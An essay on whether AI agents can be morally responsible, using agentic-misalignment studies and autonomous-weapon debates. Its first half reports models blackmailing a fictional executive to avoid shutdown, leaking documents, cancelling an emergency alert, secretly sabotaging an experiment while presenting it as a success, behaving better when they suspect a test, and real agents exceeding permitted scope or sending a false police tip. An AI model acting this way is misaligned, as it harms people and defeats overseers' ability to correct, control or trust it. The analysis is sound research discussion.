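Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where each could read the company's email and act without asking anyone. In the best-known scenario, as VentureBeat describes it, the model learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle Johnson is having an affair and that the company will shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. In one run, Claude told Johnson it would send details of the affair to his wife and the board if he went ahead with the shutdown. It added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Johnson was fictional, so the message harmed nobody.

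Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

The researchers also varied the pressure on the models. In some versions, a model faced both a threat to its existence and a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. In another, the replacement was a newer, better model with the same objectives, so there was no conflict, but some models still resorted to blackmail. In a separate scenario, where models could leak a military contractor's documents, all 16 did so at least occasionally when their goals conflicted with the company's new direction, even without a threat of replacement. With neither a threat nor a conflict, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

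### How 2026 models behave on the same test

Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the test, meaning that it never blackmails. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an outside replication of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario, with models from several companies. None of its 48 runs produced the harmful action, but there were only three runs for each combination of model, scenario and prompting method. A model that blackmails a third of the time would have about a 30% chance of not doing so in three runs. Some of the blackmail runs also ended before the model had finished refusing.

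A score of zero on a well-known test is hard to interpret, because the models may have learned the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first model to score zero. In documentation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it withheld the model's full results because the model so often wrote that it was being tested, and its conduct might therefore not be representative. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios.

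Anthropic also found that training on prompts very similar to the test lowers the blackmail rate without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero this way but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports failures in new scenarios. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it secretly made the experiment ineffective while presenting it as a success. Ten of the other models never interfered in secret, though most of them sometimes blocked or changed the work and told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios likely to produce failures, so these figures do not rank the models or predict how often such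 failures happen at work.

### Did another action exist?

Anthropic said at the time that it had limited the models' choices in the 2025 scenario to push them towards certain actions (Fortune, 2025). But the model still had alternatives to blackmail. It could have done nothing, in which case the wipe would have gone ahead at five o'clock. It could also have asked Johnson for a delay without mentioning the affair, or put its case to the board it was threatening to inform.

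Perhaps none of this would have saved the model or its goal, but the question is whether the model could have avoided being a cause of the harm. If the harm is that someone blackmails Johnson, sending the threat has an avoidance potential of 0 and accepting replacement has an avoidance potential of 1, so the formula gives as clear a result as it did for Sniper 1.

The formula can also give a high score to an alternative that is no better than blackmail. In one run, instead of blackmailing Johnson, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated system and emailed his wife about the affair, citing an invented company policy that required it to notify her. The email asked for nothing in return, so it was not blackmail, and sending it therefore also has an avoidance potential of 1. But nobody could reasonably demand that the model send it, so the argument that there was a reasonable alternative must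 depend on accepting replacement and on the honest requests for a delay.

### What repeated runs show

Claude Opus 4 refrained from blackmail in 4 per cent of its runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 21 per cent. These runs do not necessarily show that the models could have done otherwise when they did blackmail.

The runs show that refraining was among the things these models could produce in that setting, which is nearly enough for alternatives in List's sense, but not that any particular run could have gone differently. The variation between runs may come from random sampling, which is not in itself a choice, and behaving inconsistently does not make a human freer either.

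The rates are also a poor measure of how available an alternative was. GPT-4.1 refrained from blackmail in 20 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 4 per cent, but it would be odd to conclude that refusing was five times as available to GPT-4.1. We would expect a blackmailer to be strongly inclined towards blackmail, and that inclination does not remove the option of refusing. Similarly, a model with a blackmail rate of zero may still have had the option of blackmail.

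One also has to look at the better runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers security tests of Claude Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. It stayed within the limits in the other 34, but that figure alone doesn't show whether it saw a reason to hold back or never met the same temptation.

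Comparing one model with another provides even weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 does not blackmail Johnson, but it is a different model with different training, so its behavior is little evidence of what Claude Opus 4 could have done. It is better evidence about Anthropic, which had ways to train a model that would refrain, though it may not have known of them in time.

### Could the model have recognised it?

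There is little basis for blaming an agent for not taking an option it had no means of noticing, and the models' written reasoning helps show what they noticed. Grok 3 Beta wrote that using the affair was "risky and unethical" but might be the most effective way to force a delay. GPT-4.5 cited the "imminent threat of termination to my existence" and called leverage over Johnson the best strategic move. Grok at least wrote down the reason against the plan before setting it aside.

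Such text may not reflect what produced the behaviour, so Lynch and colleagues treat it cautiously and also look at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. In one of their scenarios, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide from his investors a payment to himself. In a similar run, it refused to send them the same figure because it would understate what the company had left. The model could evidently recognise the problem, but it is less certain whether it did so in the first run, where it may have read different material or read it in a different order.

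In a more direct check in the 2025 experiment, the researchers told the models not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, and blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Because the instruction described the wrong and forbade it, ignorance of the alternative is hardly an excuse in the remaining 37 per cent of cases. The fall also suggests that the models responded to the instruction, though not reliably.

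Anthropic's later work may explain how a model could know that blackmail is wrong and still do it. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mostly from the model's initial training on text, and that further training did too little to discourage it. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of that further training consisted of conversations without tool use. The model had learned how to discuss right and wrong with a user, but much less about how to apply this when it could send emails and had to act before a deadline.

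The remedies fit this explanation. Training a model on examples in which an AI declines a similar temptation reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Rewriting the same examples so that the AI also weighed its values reduced it to 3 per cent. A third set of examples did as well with far less text, although the AI in them faced no temptation and only advised a user with an ethical dilemma. If practice at giving reasons to others changes how a model itself behaves, recognising those reasons probably plays some part in its conduct. The earlier models had the relevant knowledge but only weak habits of using it.

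### Could one reasonably demand that it accept replacement?

We often excuse people for what they do under threat, as we excuse a driver who gives his car to an armed carjacker. Few people would blame an innocent employee for threatening to expose Johnson's affair if he were planning to kill her at 5 p.m., but we would blame her if he were planning to make her redundant. Whether we should blame the model depends heavily on whether being replaced is more like being killed or being made redundant.

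*AM-Bench* (2026), a suite of tests for agent misbehaviour, borrows a model of human fraud whose three elements are pressure, opportunity and a rationalisation that makes the act seem acceptable to the person committing it. All three were present in the simulated company. They help to explain why someone cheats, but they don't remove blame. An accountant with gambling debts and access to the accounts who tells himself he is only borrowing the money is still to blame for stealing it. Pressure excuses an act only when the alternative would demand too great a sacrifice.

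Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula makes the role of cost plain. Sending the threat makes the blackmail certain and accepting replacement rules it out, so the difference in probability is 1 and the model's blameworthiness is

(*N* − cost of being replaced) / *N*.

With *N* at 100, a cost of 5 gives 0.95 and a cost of 90 gives 0.1, so the result depends on the cost, which nobody knows how to measure.

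Without blackmail, a model's goal might have been abandoned. That risk can't excuse the models that resorted to blackmail even though their successor had the same objectives, since the successor would have pursued the goal at least as well. Some of those models wrote that they distrusted the successor's true intentions, which would be a better excuse if they had been given evidence for that suspicion.

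Another possible harm is the loss of existence, though it is not obvious what would cease to exist. If the wipe removes one company's installation, the weights still exist elsewhere and remain in use. The records of that deployment would be gone, as when an employee loses her notes and her job but not her life. If the company held the only copy, the wipe would be more like death, but calling it a harm would still assume that ending a model is bad *for the model*.

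Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, take that possibility seriously without asserting it. On the Aristotelian view they explore, a rational agent flourishes by pursuing its own projects and needs protection from arbitrary interference. An AI capable of flourishing would therefore lose something if people shut it down arbitrarily. But replacing a program with a better one is not obviously arbitrary, and they describe a self-respecting agent as one that demands a justification for interference. The model could have demanded one by email without mentioning the affair.

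The strength of a model's preference to continue should not by itself determine how bad replacement is for it. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tests models on 1,000 cases in which something threatens their survival, and links their risky behaviour to a "self-preservation characteristic". If a strong preference of this kind were enough to make replacement a serious loss, a developer could create an excuse through training, because the more a model resisted replacement, the less anyone could blame it for blackmail. A miser may hate losing ten pounds more than most people hate losing a month's wages, but that doesn't excuse him for stealing. We make more allowance for someone with a severe phobia, but we do so because she suffers, so we would still need to know whether a model can suffer.

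A threat excuses an agent only if the agent acted because of it. A driver who would have lent robbers his car anyway cannot use their gun as an excuse. In the blackmail scenario, the pressure evidently mattered, since misconduct almost disappeared without it. The models that leaked documents when they faced no threat do not have this excuse. Later results vary. According to *SurvAIval* (2026), Hopman and colleagues found that a threat of deletion increased scheming by Gemini 3 Pro under altered instructions. It also reports that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents took a forbidden shortcut.

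Avoiding even a very great loss does not excuse every act. In a contrived scenario, Johnson was trapped in a server room in a medical emergency, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it, which would have left him to die. English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, so a person who did this to save her own life could be convicted. If we may demand that much of a person, we may also demand it of a model whose loss is far less certain.

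On current evidence, accepting replacement was an eligible alternative to blackmail, because the known and serious harm to Johnson outweighs a possible harm to the model. This judgement could change if we learned that ending a model harms it as death harms a person.

### Does suspecting a test change the verdict?

The researchers had Claude first consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not assign the belief, however, so something else about those runs may have contributed to both the stated conclusion and the behaviour.

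An actor who threatens another actor on stage is not blackmailing anyone, and a model that was sure Johnson did not exist would be in much the same position. But a model that suspects a simulation is usually not certain of it, and so still bears some responsibility. Suppose the model believes with probability *q* that the company is real, and is certain that the threat will harm Johnson if he exists. In Beckers's measure, sending the threat raises the probability of harm from 0 to *q*, and the probability of causing harm by the same amount. The degree of responsibility is then *q* + α*q*. At *q* = 0.1, this is a tenth of what it would be for a model certain that the company is real.

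Suspicion also weakens the model's excuse, because in a test the threat of replacement is as fictional as Johnson.

| | If the model sends the threat | If the model accepts replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The company is real | Johnson suffers | the company shuts the model down |
| The company is a test | nobody suffers | the shutdown never happens |

A model that doubts the harm is real should also doubt the cost. Suppose replacement would cost 90 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's scale, with *N* at 100. A model certain that everything is real has a blameworthiness of 0.1. If it thinks there is only a one-half chance that everything is real, the expected cost falls to 45, and its blameworthiness is 0.5 × (100 − 45)/100 = 0.275. The doubting model is more to blame because it risked harming someone to avoid a loss it thought only 50% likely to be real. At low costs, doubt reduces the blame instead.

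The 6.5 per cent figure is also relevant to recognition, because a model that behaves well when it thinks researchers are watching seems to know which behaviour they want. Similarly, an employee who is honest only in front of her manager shows that she knows the rules, but her honesty there is weak evidence of how she behaves alone. Anthropic did not rely on Claude Haiku 4.5's results for the same reason.

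The 2025 pattern does not always hold. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 runs in which it did not write this. There were too few runs for the difference to mean much.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the connection open. A person misled in this way by a trusted supervisor would have a good excuse, and much of the blame would fall on whoever set up the exercise. The excuse is weaker for Claude Mythos 5, because when Anthropic edited the record of one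 incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still went ahead. In some of the incidents, though, the models tried to stop.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes how Claude models, while carrying out ordinary tasks, submitted sensitive forms and got round limits on access to data, sometimes on websites run by US government agencies. Nobody had threatened the models, and Anthropic judged the effects minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it could have stopped.

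The best-known case fits this diagnosis less well than the others. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a message claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. The site marked the message as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic did not discover the message until late September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

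Claude Haiku 4.5 could have left the form unsent at no disadvantage to itself, but it is doubtful whether it recognised a reason to. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. A person doing the same job would have known that the page concerned a real family. The model has surely learned enough about murder inquiries to explain why false tips are harmful, so the failure looks like carelessness, which can be blameworthy in a person who could have taken more care.

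The persistence cases are easier to judge on this condition. A restriction is a sign that someone does not want the agent to go further, and the downside of respecting it was an unfinished task. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Claude agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form. It is hard to think of anything the agents would have lost by not filing them.

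Lynch and colleagues also recall a case closer to the blackmail that happened outside the laboratory. A volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. It did not face shutdown, only a rejected contribution, which human programmers routinely accept.

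### Is stopping always an eligible alternative?

Asking a machine to stop seems less demanding than asking a person to. A machine has no family to support or career to protect, and its user can usually give the task to someone else. If stopping is always possible and requires almost no sacrifice, every agent that causes harm by continuing meets the avoidance-opportunity condition.

Stopping may harm other people, though. A car that halts on a level crossing endangers its passengers, and a program that abandons the transfer of a hospital's records halfway may leave doctors with two incomplete sets. GPT-5.5 had sent a figure to 11 investors before it read the documents that cast doubt on that figure. Stopping then would have kept it from contributing further but left the investors misinformed.

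In another run of that scenario, GPT-5.5 wrote to investors to warn them not to rely on the figure, although the founder had told it to take no further action. A human assistant who had sent the misleading letters might feel obliged to do the same. There is a reason to ask more restraint of a machine, because it may have misread the files and thousands of copies may make the same mistake. Refusing further work and telling the founder why would have been safer, but it would not have protected the investors from him.

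Stopping must also be possible in practice. Some software prompts a model repeatedly until it reports success, and training that rewards only finished tasks may leave it with little tendency to give up. The model can still stop, but whether it is reasonable to demand this depends partly on whether anyone has given it a way to report that it cannot finish, which developers can easily provide.

Willingness to stop should not be confused with obedience, because a model can accept being switched off without doing whatever it is told. Refusing to help a dishonest founder, for example, is itself a way of stopping. Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on the principles of an inherently subordinate agent, which takes its aims from humans. These models were the least inclined to resist human control, but they were also the ones users could most easily turn to harmful ends.

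A sensible rule is that stopping is an eligible alternative when it leaves matters no worse than the agent found them. Otherwise, the agent should make things safe, or tell someone who can, before stopping. Under this rule, the agent had an eligible alternative in the blackmail case and in nearly all of the October incidents.

### Was the blackmailing model to blame?

If the company had been real, the model would have met the causal relevancy condition. Its message was a necessary part of what put Johnson under threat, along with his affair and his wish to keep it secret. Claude Haiku 4.5's message helped cause a false tip to reach the police website, but it didn't cause a wasted investigation, because none took place.

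The blackmailing model meets the avoidance-opportunity condition in substance as well as form, unlike Voyager or Uber's software. It could have refrained from sending the threat, some of the models described the blackmail as wrong in their reasoning, and nothing we know about models makes it unreasonable to expect them to accept replacement. The false tip is a weaker case, because Claude Haiku 4.5 may not have recognised that its example was more than an example.

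The case for blame fails on the agency condition, though by a smaller margin than before. The models planned, gave reasons and sometimes mentioned a moral objection. But the objection carried so little weight that a model's guess about whether it was in a test could be associated with an almost ninefold difference in the rate of blackmail. There is also no sign that any of the models could stand by a decision afterwards or come to regret it. A model that had learned from many stories how a threatened machine behaves might write the same words without holding the values they express. So the model is not morally responsible, although a human employee who did the same would be. A company that gave such a model unsupervised access to its email after Anthropic had published these results would also have had a reasonable alternative, which was to supervise the model or withhold access.

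## An autonomous weapon that kills surrendering soldiers

A company can supervise a language model that might blackmail its staff, but armies want autonomous weapons partly because human supervision is slow and depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. If such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human soldier did it, it may be hard to find anyone to blame. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that it would therefore be wrong to use such weapons at all.

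### The bombed column

Sparrow imagines an aircraft that flies itself and picks its own targets. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, pose no threat and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft knows what it is doing and has not mistaken the soldiers for something else or misunderstood its orders. Its reason might be that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that it wants revenge for other robots destroyed in battle. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

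As Sparrow says, no weapon of the time came close to this description. The Kargu-2 drone is a more recent and less clear case. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, mention a United Nations panel's report that it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator. Retreating soldiers, unlike surrendering ones, are generally lawful targets.

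Sparrow thinks fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them and why. He accepts that war brings occasional accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he thinks it is wrong to use a type of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

### Why learning machines are a problem for their makers

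Three years earlier, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* had made a more general argument about machines that learn. We normally decide whether the manufacturer or the user is responsible by asking who had control. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. The manufacturer passes control to the user through instructions, written or understood, that explain what the product will do.

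A machine that keeps learning after delivery does things that no instructions describe. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average performance will improve, but could not have predicted this delay. The lift learns by trial and error, so its makers have to let it make errors. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame them for the delay.

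He also thinks that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, so they must find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow thinks armies can and should do without autonomous weapons.

### Which condition each party allegedly fails

Neither philosopher uses Braham and van Hees's three conditions, but their claims about the bombing translate roughly as follows.

| | Agency | Causal relevancy | Avoidance opportunity |
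|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | meets it | doubtful, because the weapon made its own choice | fails it, because she could not predict or control the attack |
| Commander | meets it | doubtful, for the same reason | fails it, because his orders did not determine the attack |
| Weapon | acts for reasons, but nobody could punish it | meets it | meets it |

Sparrow would blame the programmer if she was negligent. But if she warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army takes on the responsibility by using it. More importantly for Sparrow, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that she neither encouraged nor foresaw. He compares blaming her for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

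The commander is like an officer who orders an artillery barrage knowing that some shells may land off target. The officer is responsible for the deaths if they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons. But he thinks a weapon that chooses its own targets differs from a shell with unreliable aim, since armies expect it to hit the right people more often. The problem is that the commander does not control the choice, however reliable the weapon is.

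The NESS test easily answers the doubts about causal relevancy. The launch, the weapon's choice and the soldiers' presence were together enough to cause the deaths, and the other two would not have been enough without the launch, so the launch was a cause. The programmer's work was a cause for the same reason. An earlier act can still be a cause when another agent's later choice also contributes, as when someone causes a death by hiring an assassin.

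Sparrow also holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But under Braham and van Hees's theory, an officer who orders a massacre and the soldiers who carry it out can all be responsible for it. The case for excusing the programmer and the commander therefore depends on the avoidance-opportunity condition.

### Can anyone punish a machine?

Sparrow says we cannot hold a machine responsible unless we can imagine punishing it. He considers docking its wages, confining it, damaging it and destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that we took seriously. If we later found out that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers' lives, because it would itself be a soldier.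 The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument against autonomous weapons the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

The ability to suffer is not one of Braham and van Hees's conditions. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, objects that we must decide whether someone is responsible before we ask whether they can be punished. A murderer who dies before the police find him cannot be punished but is still to blame. Sparrow could reply that the murderer was the kind of being that people can punish. He would then have to explain why a capacity to suffer matters to responsibility and not just to punishment. The best explanation may be Véliz's claim that a being without feelings cannot understand what is wrong with hurting others. That would be a reason to think the weapon fails the agency condition.

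Porter also thinks that Sparrow gives the aircraft too much of a mind for his own argument to work. Sparrow describes it as acting deliberately, with full knowledge of the likely consequences, and it is far from clear why something like that could not suffer in its own way. If we take the description literally, the aircraft seems as responsible as a human pilot would be.

Lauwaert and Oimann agree with Sparrow that only something that can feel can be responsible, but they point out that feeling isn't enough. A dog can feel pain, but we don't blame it for knocking over a vase with its tail. Lauwaert and Oimann leave open whether machines could ever feel. If a scientist replaced a person's neurons one at a time with microchips that did exactly the same job, it would be rash to insist that the person could no longer be in pain. For the same reason, it would be rash to rule out pain in robots.

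Thomas Hellström suggests that a weapon trained with rewards and penalties may be sensitive to something like praise and blame. Goetze (2022) replies in *Mind the Gap* that retraining a weapon is more like retraining a dangerous dog than blaming a person. When we blame people, we want them to acknowledge the reasons they ignored. A penalty in training can make a weapon less likely to bomb surrendering soldiers even if it doesn't recognise any reason to spare them.

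### Launching the weapon as the avoidable act

A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still to blame because he chose to drink and drive. Lauwaert and Oimann make the same point about a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. They extend this reasoning to a commander who launches an autonomous weapon knowing that such weapons sometimes kill the wrong people.

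The avoidance-opportunity condition allows this, because the opportunity need not come at the last moment. Suppose tests show that an autonomous aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers in 2 per cent of its encounters with them. A commander wants to attack a column and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance it will try to surrender. He could instead send a remotely piloted aircraft, whose pilots bomb surrendering soldiers in 0.1 per cent of encounters, or call off the attack.

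| Commander's choice | Probability that he contributes to killing surrendering soldiers | Avoidance potential |
|---|---|---|
| autonomous aircraft | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.998 |
| remotely piloted aircraft | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| no attack | 0 | 1 |

If he sends the autonomous aircraft and it bombs surrendering soldiers, he meets the condition, as long as it was reasonable to demand that he send the piloted one. He could not have predicted this bombing, but he did not need to, because he could compare the risks. His excuse would be better if the enemy had jammed the radio links and the piloted aircraft could not fly.

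Suppose the error rates are the other way round, with 0.1 per cent for the autonomous aircraft and 2 per cent for the pilots. The autonomous aircraft is then the safest means of attack, and only calling off the attack has a higher avoidance potential. If the attack was necessary to save a besieged town, we could not reasonably demand that he call it off, so he would not be responsible for the deaths. If it had little military value, he should have called it off, and he would be responsible even though he chose the safest aircraft.

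Matthias considers error rates in a footnote and dismisses them, because a statistic about many machines does not guarantee that a particular machine will work. That is true of a single flight, but many decisions cover more than one. An official who approves 500 flights, each with a 0.002 probability of such a killing, has a probability of

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

of contributing to at least one. She cannot say which flight it will be. But a manufacturer who knows that one in 500 of his heaters catches fire cannot say whose house will burn either, and we would still blame him for selling them. Matthias accepts something similar in another footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. Porter counts harms within a known and accepted error rate as foreseen, even if nobody wanted them.

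Error rates also affect how responsible the commander is. On Beckers's measure, if he launches the aircraft with the 2 per cent error rate, his degree of responsibility is 0.002 × (1 + α), where α is the weight given to causing the harm. If he had expected it to bomb surrendering soldiers half the time, the figure would be 0.05 × (1 + α), 25 times as high.

Sparrow's worry about fairness still has some force. Suppose two commanders launch identical aircraft on the same information, and only one of the columns surrenders and is killed. We can blame both commanders equally for taking the same risk, but only one can be responsible for deaths, because only one contributed to any, and that difference is due to luck.

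Requiring a person to approve every attack would create a later opportunity to prevent a wrongful one. Sparrow thinks this would help for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as battles become too fast for human decisions. Even the person approving an attack may depend on software. A fighter pilot who sees an icon labelled as an enemy may have only seconds to decide and no independent way to check the label.

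### Harms that nobody foresaw

Cases with known error rates are easy, and Porter concentrates on harms that the people involved did not foresee and were not negligent in failing to foresee. In one of her examples, a missile destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory as planned, but debris contaminates the only source of clean drinking water for a village below. Nobody had realised the water supply was at risk.

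Porter's four conditions for responsibility are the capacities of a responsible agent, some causal contribution, control and knowledge. Braham and van Hees have no separate knowledge condition, but an agent can compare avoidance potentials only if she has some idea of what her actions might lead to. Porter's control and knowledge conditions therefore both bear on whether someone had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the harm.

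Porter tests the control condition separately for people who use a system and for those who design or approve it. Both groups decide to put the system to work, so in one sense its conduct starts with them. But unexpected interactions between a system's parts and its surroundings can produce behaviour that none of its designers intended, and the system then no longer responds to its designers' or users' reasons. A user may be able to intervene in theory but lack the time or understanding to do so usefully.

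She therefore accepts that people sometimes lack the control and knowledge that responsibility normally requires, but she denies that this leaves a gap. In her view, people who delegate a task to a machine must answer for how it performs, meaning that others can demand a justification from them. This is weaker than moral responsibility as Braham and van Hees understand it. People who delegate are also to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk. This test for blame is closer to Braham and van Hees's, because it also goes back to the decision to use the machine.

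Whether a harm was unforeseeable depends partly on how hard people looked for it. Suppose an aircraft spares the surrendering soldiers in all 300 of its test encounters. An aircraft with an error rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the commander cannot treat the tests as proof that the aircraft is safe. If the tests never included surrendering soldiers, the people who designed the tests have a poor excuse for not foreseeing the harm. An adaptive weapon may also start to behave differently after testing, but someone could have stopped it from learning in the field.

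Some failures would escape any reasonable testing. Lauwaert and Oimann deny that a lack of control alone creates a responsibility gap, but they allow that one might exist when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

### Is any blame missing?

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps. On their view, either the harm is blameless or designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) add that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what a machine did but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible, so blame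 cannot be both fitting and impossible.

This is a good objection to their definition, but we can avoid the contradiction by saying only that blame *seems* fitting. We then have to ask whether the appearance is misleading. Suppose a commander sends a well-trained pilot with an excellent record, and the pilot unexpectedly bombs surrendering soldiers. We blame the pilot and excuse the commander. If the commander instead sends a machine with an equally good record and it does the same thing, he has done nothing worse than before, so we should presumably excuse him again, but this time there is no pilot to blame.

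Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that no blame is missing, because nothing guarantees that the amount of blame stays the same when a machine replaces a person. They think a young child, whom we do not blame, is a more appropriate comparison for a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make choices that their commanders do not control, but they are too young to be fully responsible, so he thinks nobody is responsible for the civilians they kill. Lauwaert and Oimann use the same comparison but conclude that the officer who armed the child is responsible. They seem to be right, because the officer could have refused to arm a child. The comparison therefore supports blaming people who deploy something that can make choices but cannot be held responsible for them. It does not support blaming a commander who had no better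 alternative.

More than one person usually decides to put a weapon into service. Braham and van Hees (2018) examine when a group's outcome leaves nobody responsible. Suppose a programmer, a safety tester and a procurement officer all vote to approve an unsafe weapon, when two votes would have been enough. Like the three walkers who lifted the tree trunk, each of them is a cause of the result, and each could have avoided being one by voting no. All three are therefore responsible if they had reason to expect the harm and it was reasonable to demand that they vote no. Sharing the decision does not by itself remove responsibility, but nobody may be responsible if each person saw only part of the evidence and that part looked harmless. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias now thinks that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

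Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to replace responsibility gaps with "control gaps". A machine has a control gap if it has less control than it should have over whether it acts as morality requires, and so exposes people to an unacceptable risk. In their example, a drunk driver who injures someone had a control gap, but a sober driver who injures someone because he was dazzled by the sun did not. The people who build and regulate machines have a duty to prevent such gaps, for example through safety engineering or meaningful human control.

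They add that the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people. That could rule out the autonomous aircraft even when its error rate is 0.1 per cent and the pilots' is 2 per cent. The commander would then have to send pilots who bomb surrendering soldiers 20 times as often, which is hard to defend unless there is another objection to the machine. Sparrow would object that the machine, unlike a pilot, cannot be held responsible for what it did.

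### Answering for a death without being to blame

Goetze's concept of moral entanglement is one way to give the victims' families an answer even if nobody is to blame. If a child pours gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, although they did nothing wrong. Similarly, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own should not simply walk away. Goetze applies the concept to people whose choices shaped what a machine did.

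The example comes from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier. In Afghanistan, his team saw a small girl who was scouting for the Taliban. Nobody suggested shooting her, although Scharre says the laws of war would have allowed it. A drone programmed to follow only those laws might have fired. Goetze argues that the drone's designers and the people who deployed it would then owe her family an apology, an explanation and, where possible, compensation, and that the designers should also change the system or perhaps give up military work.

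This would meet Sparrow's demand that relatives learn why someone died, but not his demand that someone be morally responsible for the death. Goetze also says the duty is stronger when the role that connects a person to the harm is more central to who that person is. An engineer who thinks of his work as just a job might then owe the girl's family less than a colleague who loves the work, which seems wrong. A better basis for the duty would be how much each of them contributed to the drone's design.

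Lauwaert and Oimann doubt that a responsibility gap would matter much. We blame people partly to prevent further harm, and a programmer may be able to prevent it by repairing the weapon. We also blame people to show respect for the victim, which a funeral can do too. These are only partial substitutes. An army needs a reason to pay for the repair, and the prospect of blame is one. A funeral honours the dead soldier but does not acknowledge that killing him was wrong, whereas the kind of apology Goetze describes could.

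### Verdicts on the weapon, the commander and the programmer

The commander and the programmer meet the agency condition. A machine-learning weapon that only sorts what its sensors detect into targets and non-targets does not, because it cannot recognise a surrender as a moral reason to hold fire. The aircraft Sparrow imagines might meet the condition, unless responsibility requires feelings or, as Hakli and Mäkelä argue, a history that no engineered machine can have.

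All three meet the causal relevancy condition, because the software, the launch and the weapon's attack were each a necessary part of what killed the soldiers.

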